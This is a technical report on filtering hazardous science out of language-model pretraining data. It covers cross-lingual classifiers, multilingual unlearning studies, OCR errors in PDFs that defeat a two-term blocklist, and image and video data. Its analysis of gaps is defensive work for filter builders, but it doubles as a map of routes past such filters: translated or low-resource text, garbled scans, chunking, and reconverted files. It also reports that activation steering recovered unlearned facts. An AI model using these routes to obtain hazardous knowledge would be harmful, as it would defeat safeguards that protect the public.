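In 2026, two overlapping teams at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, published studies of how well quality filters work in languages they were not trained on. Quality filters select informative, well-written pages to train language models on.

The method depends on a multilingual encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. One such encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, was trained on about 100 languages and gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings in any of them, as with the English word "science" and the German "Wissenschaft". A small classifier that learns to separate good pages from bad ones by their embeddings in one language may be able to do the same in another.

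In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on different groups of languages to separate high-quality text, such as exam questions and answers to instructions, from random web pages. They then had each classifier rank French web pages and compared its ranking with that of a classifier trained on French. The classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the French one, where 1 would mean an identical order. That was almost as high as the 0.89 for a classifier trained on six Romance languages, including French.

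When trained without French, the Romance classifier had a correlation of only 0.71. Turki and colleagues suggest that it had learned Spanish and Italian grammatical patterns that do not quite fit French. But they also trained it on a broader set of high-quality examples than the other two classifiers, which could explain the drop instead.

They then trained language models with 1 billion parameters on the French pages that each classifier selected. The model trained on the Nordic classifier's selection averaged 41.5% across a set of French tests, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier's selection and 39.5% for unfiltered text. Changing the random sample used to train a classifier can shift the French average by 0.8 points, so the Nordic and French classifiers effectively tied. That is still impressive for a classifier trained without any French, but less so than Turki and colleagues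 suggest when they say that the Nordic languages share no vocabulary or syntax with French. The languages are distantly related, use the same alphabet and have many borrowed words in common.

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, used machine translation to avoid needing labelled examples in each language. They translated a random 0.1% of the web text in 100 languages into English with a 32-billion-parameter model, and scored the translations with existing English quality classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the embeddings of the original pages, so the finished network can score pages without translating them.

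Translating the sample, about 5 million documents, took roughly 750 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Translating all of the text would take about a thousand times as long, or more than twenty times the computing that Sabolčec and colleagues used to train all their test models. They translated non-English pages into English, rather than the reverse, because they wanted the network to learn from what people publish in each language and because their translation model was better at translating into English.

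The resulting classifiers did about as well as the best existing multilingual ones at selecting training data for models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A version trained only on English pages still did well on most tests. At 8 billion parameters, however, the model trained on its selections scored 59.3% on a test of cultural knowledge, compared with 61.6% for the model trained on selections from the version that had learned from all the languages.

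The classifiers were weaker in languages outside their training set. They still scored encyclopedia-style articles above ordinary web pages, even in Basque, which has no known relatives. But the scores were generally lower, and they rose as the team added training languages. The team had no good test data for languages outside the 100 largest, so they compared their classifier's scores with those of three large language models. The scores agreed to some extent in nearly every language tested. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the language models may understand these languages as poorly as the classifier does.

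### Why the results may not hold for hazards

The difference between quality filters and hazard filters matters most when the developer sets a threshold. Quality filters usually keep the best tenth of the pages in each language, so only the ranking has to carry over from one language to the next. Hazard filters typically compare each page's score with a fixed threshold, as the *Deep Ignorance* classifier did. If all scores are lower in Vietnamese, a hazardous Vietnamese page can rank above nearly every other Vietnamese page and still fall below the threshold. The shift can be large. The Nordic classifier ranked French web pages well but gave nine in ten of them a score below 0.027, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could set a separate threshold for each language, but would need labelled hazardous pages in that language to choose it sensibly.

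It is also impossible to be sure what a transferred classifier has learned. Turki and colleagues say that theirs may have learned to recognize formatting that high-quality examples share across languages, such as Wikipedia markup or the layout of instruction data. Relying on that formatting does little harm in a quality filter, because pages that have it tend to be good. A hazard filter that took the equivalent shortcut would flag anything that looks like a scientific paper, so it would remove a great deal of harmless science and miss hazardous material in a forum post.

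Training on harder counterexamples reduces this problem. Turki and colleagues improved their French and Spanish results by training the classifier against fluent but uninformative pages instead of random ones. A hazard classifier would need counterexamples in more than one language, drawn from harmless texts on neighbouring subjects such as general biology.

Translation probably also causes more labelling errors for hazards than for quality. A well-organised article is still recognisable as one after a clumsy translation, but a hazard label may depend on a single technical term, and translators, human or machine, handle rare terms worst. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, so these errors could matter a good deal. Sabolčec and colleagues suggest applying their method to toxicity in future work, but they did not test it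 on weapons-relevant science.

None of the filtering experiments described here or in the earlier sections measured a hazard filter's recall in a second language. The quality results make it plausible that a hazard classifier would carry over to other languages to some extent, especially well-resourced ones, but they don't give developers a recall figure to use in the missed-amount formula.

### Nine classifiers and 1,811 languages

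*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the Apertus models, which Swiss institutions built and released openly. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens. The training data covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. The team trained toxicity classifiers for nine of these languages and removed the 5% of documents that scored highest in each.

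The toxicity filter covered nine of the corpus's 1,811 languages. Those nine make up a much larger share of the text than of the language count, because a small number of languages supply most of the text on the web. The other languages had no toxicity classifier, so recall in the missed-amount formula was zero for them, and any toxic text they contained stayed in. The later training data, which teaches the model to talk to users, covers 149 languages, many more than the filter did.

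Removing a fixed share avoids the threshold problem, because only the ranking within each language matters. But the amount removed then no longer depends on how much of the text is toxic. If 8% of the documents in a language were toxic, a 5% cut would leave three in eight of them in the corpus, even if the classifier ranked them perfectly. If only 1% were toxic, at least four in five of the removed documents would be harmless. Weapons-relevant text makes up far less than 1% of a web corpus, so nearly everything removed by a 5% cut would be harmless. A developer might accept that, since the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist removed an even larger share with little harm to the models' performance.

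A toxicity classifier would not catch weapons-relevant science in any language, because it looks for abusive or offensive writing and a technical paper contains none. Even the Apertus team, which was committed to multilingual training, covered few languages with a content classifier.

### Languages that nobody meant to include

A developer with no filter for other languages could remove those languages altogether, but a model can still learn some of a language from the small amount of text that gets through. GPT-2 learned basic French from a corpus that OpenAI had filtered to keep only English pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the roughly 40 gigabytes of text, or 0.025%. Earlier research on learning to translate without paired examples had used about 500 times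 as much French.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" reports GPT-2's translation scores on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. From French into English it scored 11.5, which beat several earlier systems that had learned without paired examples but fell far short of the best one at the time, which scored 33.5. GPT-2 probably did better in this direction because it wrote English well and only had to understand the French.

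Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found non-English text throughout the standard English corpora. It made up less than 1% of some corpora, which is within the error rate of a good language detector, but even that share amounts to hundreds of millions of tokens in a large modern corpus. Models performed better in a language when their training data contained more of it.

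Language labels are also unreliable in deliberately multilingual corpora. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) checked samples by hand from 205 single-language datasets in five public collections. At least 15 datasets contained no usable text, and in a significant share of the rest, fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. The problems were worst in low-resource languages, and many datasets had wrong or ambiguous language labels. If a pipeline chooses a filter by detected language, a mislabelled page goes to the wrong filter or to none. Hindi typed in Latin letters, which is common online, could easily be mislabelled.

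GPT-2's French is a poor guide to how much hazardous knowledge enters through stray foreign text, though. Every French sentence teaches a model some French, just as every unlabelled story taught Spanish to the models that Shilov and colleagues trained, but very few French sentences teach anything about pathogens. If an English corpus contained 300 million stray tokens in other languages and 0.01% of them were hazardous, the model would be trained on about 30,000 hazardous tokens from this source, far fewer than an English filter with 98% recall would probably miss in English. Stray text matters more because it shows that developers cannot assume a language is absent from a corpus after removing it.

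### Whether a fact carries over from one language to another

If a hazardous Korean page gets past the filter, the model may be able to use what it learned in any language, or only when a user writes in Korean. Researchers have studied this by teaching models invented facts in one language and asking about them in others. They use invented facts because these cannot have been in the pretraining data.

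In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind covering 174 combinations of language and script. Using three model families (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3), they fine-tuned a separate model in each of 27 languages, mostly on facts about fictional people. They then measured the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of the correct answer, and how much fine-tuning had raised it.

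| Languages of question and answer | Tiny Aya | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the language the model learned the fact in | +0.85 | +0.84 | +0.76 |
| Question in another language, answer in the original one | +0.49 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Both in another language | +0.14 | +0.10 | +0.03 |

The models could handle questions in many languages but mostly had trouble producing the answer in a language other than the one they had learned it in. Skow and colleagues counted a fact as accessible in another language if the answer's probability rose by at least 0.05 to 0.10 or more. By that fairly low standard, facts were accessible in about 65% of the other languages for Tiny Aya and Qwen3, and about 30% for Llama 3. Facts learned in Spanish spread furthest in all three model families.

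Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found the same pattern when they had models write out their answers. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model facts about 200 fictional authors in one of five languages and had another model judge whether its answers meant the same as the correct ones. After learning the facts in English, the model scored 93 out of 100 on English questions and between 10 and 15 on questions in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. When the researchers told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points on German questions and by 27 to 30 points on questions in the other three languages.

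That gain varied by language. For facts learned in Turkish, asking in English and telling the model to answer in Turkish added 33 points. For facts learned in Chinese, the equivalent instruction added only 11 points, although Chinese has much more pretraining data than Turkish. Part of the reason may be that Turkish, unlike Chinese, shares an alphabet with English.

Xiang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations when it read the same question in two languages. The activations stayed similar through most of the layers and diverged in the last few, where the model prepares its output in a particular language. They interpret this to mean that the model retrieves the fact but has trouble expressing it. They add that similar activations do not prove the model is using the same fact.

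The WMDP benchmark is in English, so it may miss hazardous knowledge that a model learned in another language. Suppose a filter missed a large amount of Russian virology and the model learned it. The model might then do much better on Russian questions but barely better on the English test, and a developer who ran only the English test would conclude that the filter had worked. Testing the filtered model on the questions translated into every major language of the corpus would catch this. Evaluators should also score answers in whichever language the model gives them.

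Weak transfer between languages offers little protection against misuse, because a user can ask a question in another language and translate the answer. It may do more to stop the model from combining what it learned in Russian with what it knows in English, which is closer to what a complicated project would need. The studies above tested only single facts, so they don't show whether it does.

Fine-tuning on invented facts also differs from pretraining in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The models learned the facts from short questions and answers, a concentrated form of teaching. In pretraining, a model is typically trained on a web page that the filter missed only once, among billions of others, so it would learn less from that page. On the other hand, the fictional authors have no connection to anything else the model has learned. A virology paper in Japanese mentions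 proteins, species and methods that the model has already encountered in English, and these could help it link the Japanese facts to its English knowledge.

### What the unlearning studies add

Skow, Xiang and their colleagues taught their models these facts so that they could later remove them. Their main results, and those of two other 2026 studies, are about whether unlearning a fact in one language also removes it in the others.

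Skow and colleagues unlearned some of the facts in the language the model had learned them in and stopped once at least 95% of the gain in that language was gone. One of their three unlearning methods, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, removed an average of 63.5% of the gain when both question and answer were in another language. It removed at least 90% in only 18% of the other languages, and in the worst language 75% of the gain remained. The most thorough method removed at least 90% in 71% of the other languages. Most of the languages where unlearning carried over worst were low-resource, but they also included Russian and Chinese.

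A model that has unlearned a fact in one script can still give it in another. In one example, Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn a fact using Hindi questions typed in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same question was in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, measured how often a fact that seems gone in one language survives in another. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 3,800 questions and answers about 200 invented people in eight languages, then unlearned 1%, 3% or 5% of the facts in all eight. They kept Spanish and Afrikaans out of both steps. Their persistence score takes the facts that the model can no longer state in one language and measures the share that it can still state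 in another.

| Share of facts unlearned | Persistence in the other trained languages | Persistence in Spanish and Afrikaans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.15 |

These are averages for one widely used method, negative preference optimisation. Even though the researchers had applied unlearning to every fact in all eight languages, up to 37% of the facts missing in one trained language could still be found in another. The scores also show that some facts had spread to the held-out languages, which the researchers never trained on, and stayed there after unlearning. Hwang and colleagues point out that both held-out languages are Indo-European and that larger models might behave differently.

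Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested a range of unlearning methods on English, Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, with Chinese and Hindi also written in Latin letters. Most methods failed to remove facts in languages other than the one used for unlearning. The exception was Lizzo and Heck's own earlier method, which finds and removes the directions in the model's parameters that encode the unwanted facts. Unlearning in several languages at once improved the results in every held-out language.

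These studies are an imperfect analogy for filtering because unlearning starts with a model that already knows the fact. When Skow and colleagues found a fact still accessible in Russian, the model had learned it in another language, and unlearning had failed to suppress it in Russian. If a filter removes every English copy of a fact, nothing is left to resurface in Russian unless a Russian copy gets into the training data. The persistence scores therefore don't estimate how much knowledge gets past a filter.

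Xiang and colleagues give another reason to distinguish unlearning from filtering. After unlearning, they shifted the model's activations in a single direction, computed from other facts, and recovered about half of the lost knowledge in the Qwen model and about 90% in a Gemma model. They conclude that unlearning had mostly suppressed the facts rather than erased them. This method could not recover facts from a model that had never read them.

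The main lesson of these studies for filter developers is to test models in other languages and scripts, because a model that fails on a subject in English can still answer in another language, or in the same language written in another script. Skow and colleagues' work on choosing languages may also be useful. They could unlearn in only three of six languages and wanted to know which three would most reduce access in the rest. Picking the three that worked best individually did not reliably give the best set, so they built a selection method that compares how the model represents the same harmless text in different languages and looks for a set that covers the others well. It left between 7.8% and 27.3% less access in the remaining languages than an average choice of three. Someone who can pay experts to label hazardous text in only a few languages faces a similar choice, although Skow and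 colleagues did not test their method on classifiers.

### Low-resource languages and scientific languages

Filters probably perform worst on text in low-resource languages. This weakness matters only if those languages contain hazardous text for the filter to miss and the model learns something useful from it.

The claim that filters are weak in languages they were not built for is well supported. An English blocklist catches little outside English, quality classifiers give lower scores to text in languages they were not trained on, and the Apertus team trained toxicity classifiers for only nine languages. None of the studies above measured how much worse a hazard filter performs in other languages, but high recall would be surprising.

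The claim that hazardous text gets through in low-resource languages is much weaker, because researchers publish little advanced science in these languages and the web contains little of it. Kreutzer and colleagues found that some of the datasets for these languages contained no usable text in any subject. Hazardous text could become more common in them if someone machine-translates a large scientific archive into dozens of languages and posts the results. Pages that an English filter would have removed could then reappear in languages where no filter works. A developer can check for this by sampling pages in a low-resource language and counting how many are technical.

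How much a model learns from such text is uncertain. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that models do worse in languages they have seen less of, so a model would probably learn less from a technical page in a language that is rare in its training data. But in the transfer experiments, facts learned in Turkish were easier to reach through English questions than facts learned in Chinese, so facts learned in a language with less training data are not always harder to reach from English.

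A rough calculation shows how much the amount of text matters. Suppose a corpus contains 300 billion tokens in one widely used scientific language and 5 billion tokens spread across 200 low-resource languages, and that 0.01% of the text in both groups is hazardous. Using the same rate for both probably overstates the share in the low-resource languages. If the filter catches 80% of the hazardous text in the scientific language and none in the others, it misses 6 million hazardous tokens in the scientific language and 500,000 in the low-resource languages combined. Recall in the scientific language would have to reach 98.3% for the two amounts to be equal.

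The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. Chinese, Russian, Japanese, German and French have long-established scientific literatures, and each has far more text on the web than any low-resource language. For a general-purpose model, they probably matter more than all the low-resource languages combined. Developers can also do the most about the problem in these languages, because multilingual encoders handle them well, translation into English is good, and experts who can label a sample are easier to find.

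A developer should start with the languages that contain the most technical text, have experts label a random sample of the pages the filter kept in each, and use the results to set a separate threshold for each language. For low-resource languages, a small sample may be enough to confirm that they contain little hazardous text for the filter to miss. Removing all scientific text in those languages would be an easy precaution, but it would do the most harm to the people who speak them, because models already have so little scientific training text in them.

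## Scanned documents and PDFs

Scientists publish most of their work as PDFs, and libraries have scanned a great deal of older writing into the same format. For years, people building open training corpora mostly ignored these files because they are hard to convert into text. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus that Hugging Face built entirely from PDFs. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl, but InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025) reports that the corpus contains 475 million documents in 1,733 languages, or roughly 3 trillion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI converted academic PDFs to train its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they supplied 805 billion tokens, or 13.6% of the pretraining mix.

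Academic papers probably contain hazardous science at a higher rate than web pages do. Suppose the rate is 0.1% in Olmo 3's PDFs and 0.01% in its 4.51 trillion tokens of web pages (both rates are invented). The PDFs would contain 805 million hazardous tokens and the web pages 451 million. A filter with 98% recall on the web pages would miss about 9 million hazardous tokens. It would need 98.9% recall on the PDFs to miss no more than that, and at 90% recall it would miss about 80 million.

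### How a PDF becomes training text

A PDF records where to draw each character on the page, but not which characters form a heading or a paragraph, or in what order to read them, according to *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt et al., 2025), the report on the Allen Institute's conversion tool. A scanned PDF may contain only a picture of each page and no characters.

Hugging Face had to decide, for each of 1.29 billion files, whether to read the embedded text or the page images. It trained a small classifier for this and used the embedded text for 918.5 million files, which takes less compute. For these files, a layout model finds the blocks on each page, such as paragraphs, tables and captions, and the software fills them with the embedded characters. The other 368.8 million files went to a vision-language model, which writes out the text from a picture of each page. The classifier's F1 score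 on files that needed the vision-language model was only 0.71, so some scans probably went through the embedded-text route, which can't read them.

The team then repaired or dropped broken tables, deleted stray chart labels, and removed page numbers and repeated headers. After that it sorted the documents by language, removed duplicates and spam, and deleted email and IP addresses. Hugging Face doesn't describe a step for detecting hazardous subjects, so a developer who trains on the corpus has to add one.

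A hazard filter can run at several points in this process, with different information available at each. Before extraction, it has only the web address, the file's metadata and any embedded text, so it can detect very little in scans. On the raw extracted text, it has everything the software recovered, including running headers that may name the subject on every page. After cleaning, it has the text the model will train on, but some tables and captions may be gone. After the developer cuts the documents into training sequences, it has only fragments. The best single point is after cleaning and before cutting, because the filter then checks the same words the model will learn from, with each document still whole. A second pass over the raw text takes little compute if the filter is a word search.

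### Garbled terms and the two-term rule

Garbled text can leave a document with fewer than the two listed terms that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist needs to flag it. Suppose a document contains n different listed terms, and extraction garbles each one independently with probability p. The document passes if every term is garbled or if exactly one survives:

P(pass) = pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹

| Listed terms in the document | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
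|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 50% | 97% |
| 10 | 1 in 110 million | 1.1% | 74% |
| 30 | practically never | 1 in 35 million | 18% |

If a document contains ten listed terms, a 10% chance of garbling each term makes no practical difference, and even a 50% chance lets only about one document in ninety through. Short documents get through more often. At the same 50% chance, an abstract with three listed terms passes half the time.

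Random character errors rarely make p very high. If the software gets one character in a hundred wrong, it damages a 15-letter term about 14% of the time. To damage 90% of such terms, it would have to get about one character in seven wrong, and a model would learn little from text with that many errors. A paper also tends to repeat its important terms, and the search needs only one clean copy of each.

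Systematic errors are different because they affect every copy of a term and may leave the text readable. Hugging Face found some PDFs with odd runs of tab, carriage-return and non-breaking-space characters in place of ordinary spaces, and could not work out why. An exact search of such a file would find single words but miss every phrase. About two-thirds of the 100 sample blocklist terms that O'Brien and colleagues published are phrases, such as "firefly luciferase". If two-thirds of terms are missed (p = 0.67), a document with ten listed terms passes about 11% of the time, and one with three passes about 75% of the time. A developer who knows about the problem can easily fix it by converting every run of blank characters to a single space before searching.

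The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the corpus, but they are concentrated in some documents. Suppose extraction garbles 2% of the terms in 95% of documents and 95% of the terms in the other 5%. The average error rate is under 7%. If every document had that error rate, a document with ten terms would pass about once in four billion. In the uneven corpus, about 4.6% of such documents pass, nearly all of them from the badly extracted group. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a filter's recall, which depends on how many documents extraction ruins and whether a model can still learn from them.

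The second condition matters because the model usually trains on the same damaged text that the filter read. A page of random symbols gets past the filter but teaches the model nothing. Hugging Face has some evidence on milder damage. It had a model score English PDFs for extraction quality from 0 to 3, where 3 means clean text and 2 means small faults such as stray spaces inside words. About 64% of the documents scored below 2.5. Test models trained only on the documents above that line did hardly better than models trained on everything. So text with small faults seems to teach nearly as well as clean text, at least for the fairly basic knowledge that these tests cover. Exact search also fails on words with stray spaces inside them.

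### How often extraction goes wrong

The best public figures on OCR accuracy come from olmOCR-bench, an English-language test of 7,010 pass-or-fail checks on 1,403 pages. According to *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025), the checks test whether a particular phrase appears exactly, two passages come out in the right order, table cells are in the right positions, or a formula displays correctly. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, compiled scores for nine current systems, including their own commercial one.

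| Page type | First olmOCR, February 2025 | olmOCR 2, October 2025 | Nine systems, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scans | 38.6% | 47.7% | 41.8–58.2% |
| Old scans of mathematics | 67.5% | 82.3% | 72.3–91.3% |
| Multi-column pages | 67.6% | 83.7% | 81.6–85.6% |
| Tables | 62.3% | 84.9% | 84.3–92.9% |
| Long passages of small print | 54.8% | 81.9% | 81.4–93.7% |

Systems have improved quickly on every page type except old scans, where the best one still fails four checks in ten. Most of the 2026 scores come from the systems' own developers. When Rangapur and colleagues reran six of the systems, the overall scores fell by 1.8 to 5.7 points. Results are even worse on handwritten pages, where the nine systems passed between 1.8% and 41.2% of the checks on a French benchmark in the same report.

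These scores are not word error rates, since a check can fail over a misplaced caption or one wrong character. The people who wrote the checks also chose hard pages. But a blocklist also needs an exact phrase, so the scores are a rough guide to how bad p could get on old scans. If p were about 0.5 there, a blocklist would still almost always catch a full paper with ten listed terms. The risk is greater for short documents, pages where the software failed completely, and corpora converted years ago with older tools.

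Extraction accuracy also varies by language. Rangapur and colleagues report that their system scored 0.70 to 0.77 out of 1 on tables in Arabic, Greek and Korean, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 in French, Chinese, Spanish, Russian and English. A scanned Korean paper may therefore contain extraction errors and also pass through a filter that may work poorly in Korean.

Vision-language models also invent text, a mistake older software didn't make. Poznanski and colleagues found that when models received only the page image, they sometimes completed unfinished sentences or invented longer passages where the image was unclear. Hugging Face found fluent invented paragraphs on about 0.1% of pages, mostly blank pages or pages of graphics. Such text looks clean, so a check for garbling won't find it. Blocklists consist of uncommon words, and a model that guesses at a smudged word will probably choose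 a common one, so a blocklist could miss the original term. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens to technical terms. Poznanski and colleagues reduced invention by giving the model the PDF's embedded text along with the image, which doesn't help with scans that have none.

### Lost tables and scrambled columns

Tables are a common casualty. Rangapur and colleagues say that current systems often cut long tables short or lose rows, and Hugging Face found that its cheap route frequently produced tables with misaligned columns or missing headers. If neither the filter nor the model receives a table, nothing leaks from it. The table may, however, have contained most of the document's listed terms. Without it, the rest of the paper can fall below two terms and stay in the corpus, with its methods section intact. The same goes for captions. (What a model learns from the figures themselves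 is a matter for image data.)

The problem is worse when a developer filters one version of a document and trains on another. For example, if the developer filters plain text but trains on a version that preserves the tables, the filter never checks those tables.

Wrong reading order does limited damage to a blocklist. When software reads straight across a two-column page, it joins each line to an unrelated one, but this breaks only phrases that run over the end of a line. The scrambled text is probably harder for a classifier, which depends on connected sentences and has usually been trained on clean ones. None of the rewritten papers in the *Deep Ignorance* classifier's training data imitated a bad scan. Scrambled and garbled copies of the labelled papers would be easy to add.

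### Long documents

PDFs are much longer than web pages. In the pool from which the Olmo 3 team drew its data, academic PDFs average about 9,600 tokens and web pages about 840. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can process 8,192 tokens at a time, so the average academic PDF is too long to process in one pass.

Checking only part of each document saves computation. Hugging Face's quality classifier scores the first 2,048 tokens and, in documents of more than 10,000 characters, also the last 2,048, and keeps the higher score. One PDF in twenty is longer than about 68,000 characters, or roughly 17,000 tokens, so the classifier covers at most a quarter of it. This is reasonable for judging quality, since a well-written report is usually well written throughout, but a hazard filter built the same way would check a long paper's abstract and reference list and skip its methods.

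Filters can also miss hazardous documents when they split them into chunks and judge each chunk separately. If a paper has ten listed terms spread evenly over ten chunks, each chunk contains only one term and passes the two-term rule, although the whole paper would be flagged. A classifier can likewise miss a hazard that comes from combining two passages that each look like ordinary laboratory science. Overlapping chunks help when the passages are close together. Summarizing the whole document could help when they are far apart, but it would take more compute.

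Removing the whole document if any chunk is flagged, as O'Brien and colleagues do, protects recall, but precision falls as documents get longer. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, it wrongly flags about 40% of harmless books that are 50 chunks long. The two-term rule has the same weakness, because almost any long biology textbook will contain two of the 6,178 technical terms. A developer could require more terms in longer documents, but then a hazardous chapter in a long, otherwise harmless book could pass the filter. Judging each chapter separately and removing only those that fail seems a better compromise.

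### Files converted again after filtering

Converting PDFs and scans to text keeps getting cheaper and better, so developers have good reason to convert old files again. Poznanski and colleagues estimate that their tool processes a million pages for under $190, compared with more than $6,200 for GPT-4o. They also tested the effect of reconverting peS2o, a collection of academic papers that earlier software had turned into text. They converted the original PDFs again and continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of each version. The model averaged 55.2 on six tests after training on the new text, compared with 53.9 after training on the old text.

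peS2o also supplied 22.9% of the mid-training mix in *Deep Ignorance*. If a developer had filtered the old text and later swapped in the new conversions, any paper that passed because its terms were garbled would now be readable and unfiltered. Deleting the papers that the filter had flagged would not solve this, since these are the ones it did not flag.

Text can also get past a filter if the file was incomplete when it was checked. Common Crawl used to cut off files at 1 megabyte, and in one 2023 crawl this truncated 25.6% of PDFs, compared with about 2% of ordinary web pages. Hugging Face downloaded 137 million of these files again, but a filter's verdict on the opening pages doesn't cover the pages recovered later. Conversion also failed entirely for about 50 million of the files that needed OCR, and a better tool may one day recover their text.

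A filter's decision to keep a document should therefore apply only to the text it checked, and any new conversion should go through the filter again. If the filter flags a clean copy of a paper, the developer can safely use the title or the publisher's identifier to find and remove scanned copies too. Software that removes duplicates by comparing text may miss a badly scanned copy.

### A test that would settle the question

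None of the filtering experiments in the earlier sections compared a hazard filter's recall on clean and extracted versions of the same papers. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* processed papers extracted from PDFs, and the filtered models still scored at chance on the cloze test. That is mildly reassuring, but the peS2o documents in its training mix average only about 370 tokens each, so many are probably abstracts.

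The test would require few resources. O'Brien and colleagues measured their blocklist on 2,444 held-out hazard-related papers, and papers on a harmless proxy such as general medicine would serve equally well. A researcher would take papers that exist both as structured text and as PDFs, and prepare several versions of each, such as the clean text, the text embedded in the PDF, a modern OCR conversion, and an OCR conversion of a page blurred and skewed to look like an old scan. Because the labels stay the same, any fall in recall comes from extraction. With about 2,400 papers, the sampling error on a recall of 98% is only 0.3 points, so even a one-point fall would probably be detectable.

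If recall stayed within a point or two on every version, developers could treat PDFs like any other text, apart from splitting and repeated conversion. If recall fell sharply on old scans, someone would still have to check whether a model learns from the papers the filter missed, by training small models on those papers in extracted form and in clean form. The peS2o comparison hints that it would. The MMLU score was 61.1 with both conversions, so the model seems to have learned about as many facts from the older, rougher text as from the better one. But that is a single comparison on a model that had already finished most of its pretraining, and MMLU may be too broad to show a difference.

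## Images, diagrams and video

Software that converts PDFs to text usually omits the figures. Many current models also train directly on pictures and video, which a text filter cannot check. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only on text.

### How models train on pictures

The simplest image data is the caption pair, a picture with a short text, often the description that a web page's author wrote for blind readers. Mixed documents keep the pictures between the same paragraphs as on the original page. For video, developers typically sample still frames at intervals and match them with a transcript of the speech.

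A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and writes text, converting each picture into lists of numbers that it processes alongside the words. Training usually scores only its predictions of the words, so the model learns from a picture mainly when the picture helps it predict nearby text. If thousands of photographs of rough, porous seams have captions about bad welds, the model learns what a bad weld looks like. Unified models also generate pictures, and training scores those too, so they can learn visual details that no text mentions.

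A vision-language model can retain details of an image that are unrelated to the text it is trained to produce. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a three-digit number to photographs of fictional people and trained a model only to name the person. They then compared the model's loss on photographs showing the person's own number with its loss on photographs showing someone else's. After 100 passes through the data, this comparison identified the right number with a score of about 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers almost always failed to get the model to state the number.

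### When the words give a picture away

Suppose a developer wanted a model that knew nothing about assembling furniture. Some bookcase leaflets explain each step in both words and drawings. A text filter would flag the words, and the drawings would go too if the pipeline deleted the whole document. But developers can extract running text and image-caption pairs separately from the same web crawl. Drawings from a page removed from the text corpus could then still end up in the image corpus, unless the developer applied each removal to everything from that address.

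In some instruction leaflets, the drawing adds information that the text leaves out. The text tells the reader to fit the bracket as shown, and only the drawing shows which way round it goes. A text-only filter can still detect the subject, but not how much detail the drawing adds. If the policy permits a general account of a subject but forbids the specifics, the text alone will look acceptable.

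A leaflet may also have no words, and whoever posts it online may caption it "finally finished!" The information is then only in the drawing, which a text filter doesn't process.

A caption can get past a blocklist even when it names the subject. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist requires two listed terms, which a caption of a dozen words will rarely contain. Flagging captions with a single listed term would catch more hazardous pictures but also remove many more harmless ones. Counting terms across the whole page that a picture came from seems better, if the developer still has the page.

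A video's transcript often reveals little about its subject. Someone demonstrating how to use a pipette says "tilt it like this" and "slowly now", which gives a text filter almost nothing to detect. The title and description usually name the subject, so a filter should check them together with the transcript. Speech recognition can also misspell technical terms, which causes a blocklist to miss them, as bad OCR does.

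### The argument from practical skill

Biosecurity researchers worry about pictures partly because much laboratory skill is tacit: people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes this as a barrier to misuse, since it has been hard for people even to begin acquiring the skills needed to work with dangerous pathogens. A photograph or video can show how to hold an instrument or what a healthy cell culture looks like. On this argument, a text filter could remove the written protocols and still leave the model images and video that show the skills hardest to acquire.

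A chatbot that only writes text can't pass on a skill that nobody can put into words, however many videos it trained on. Images and video in the training data matter more if the skill can be described but few people have written it down, because the model might then write the description itself. They also matter more if users can upload a photograph and ask what went wrong, or if the model can draw diagrams.

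Whether a model can write that missing description depends on how well it turns what it was trained on into knowledge it can express in text. Researchers have tested this only with fairly simple facts.

### From pictures to words

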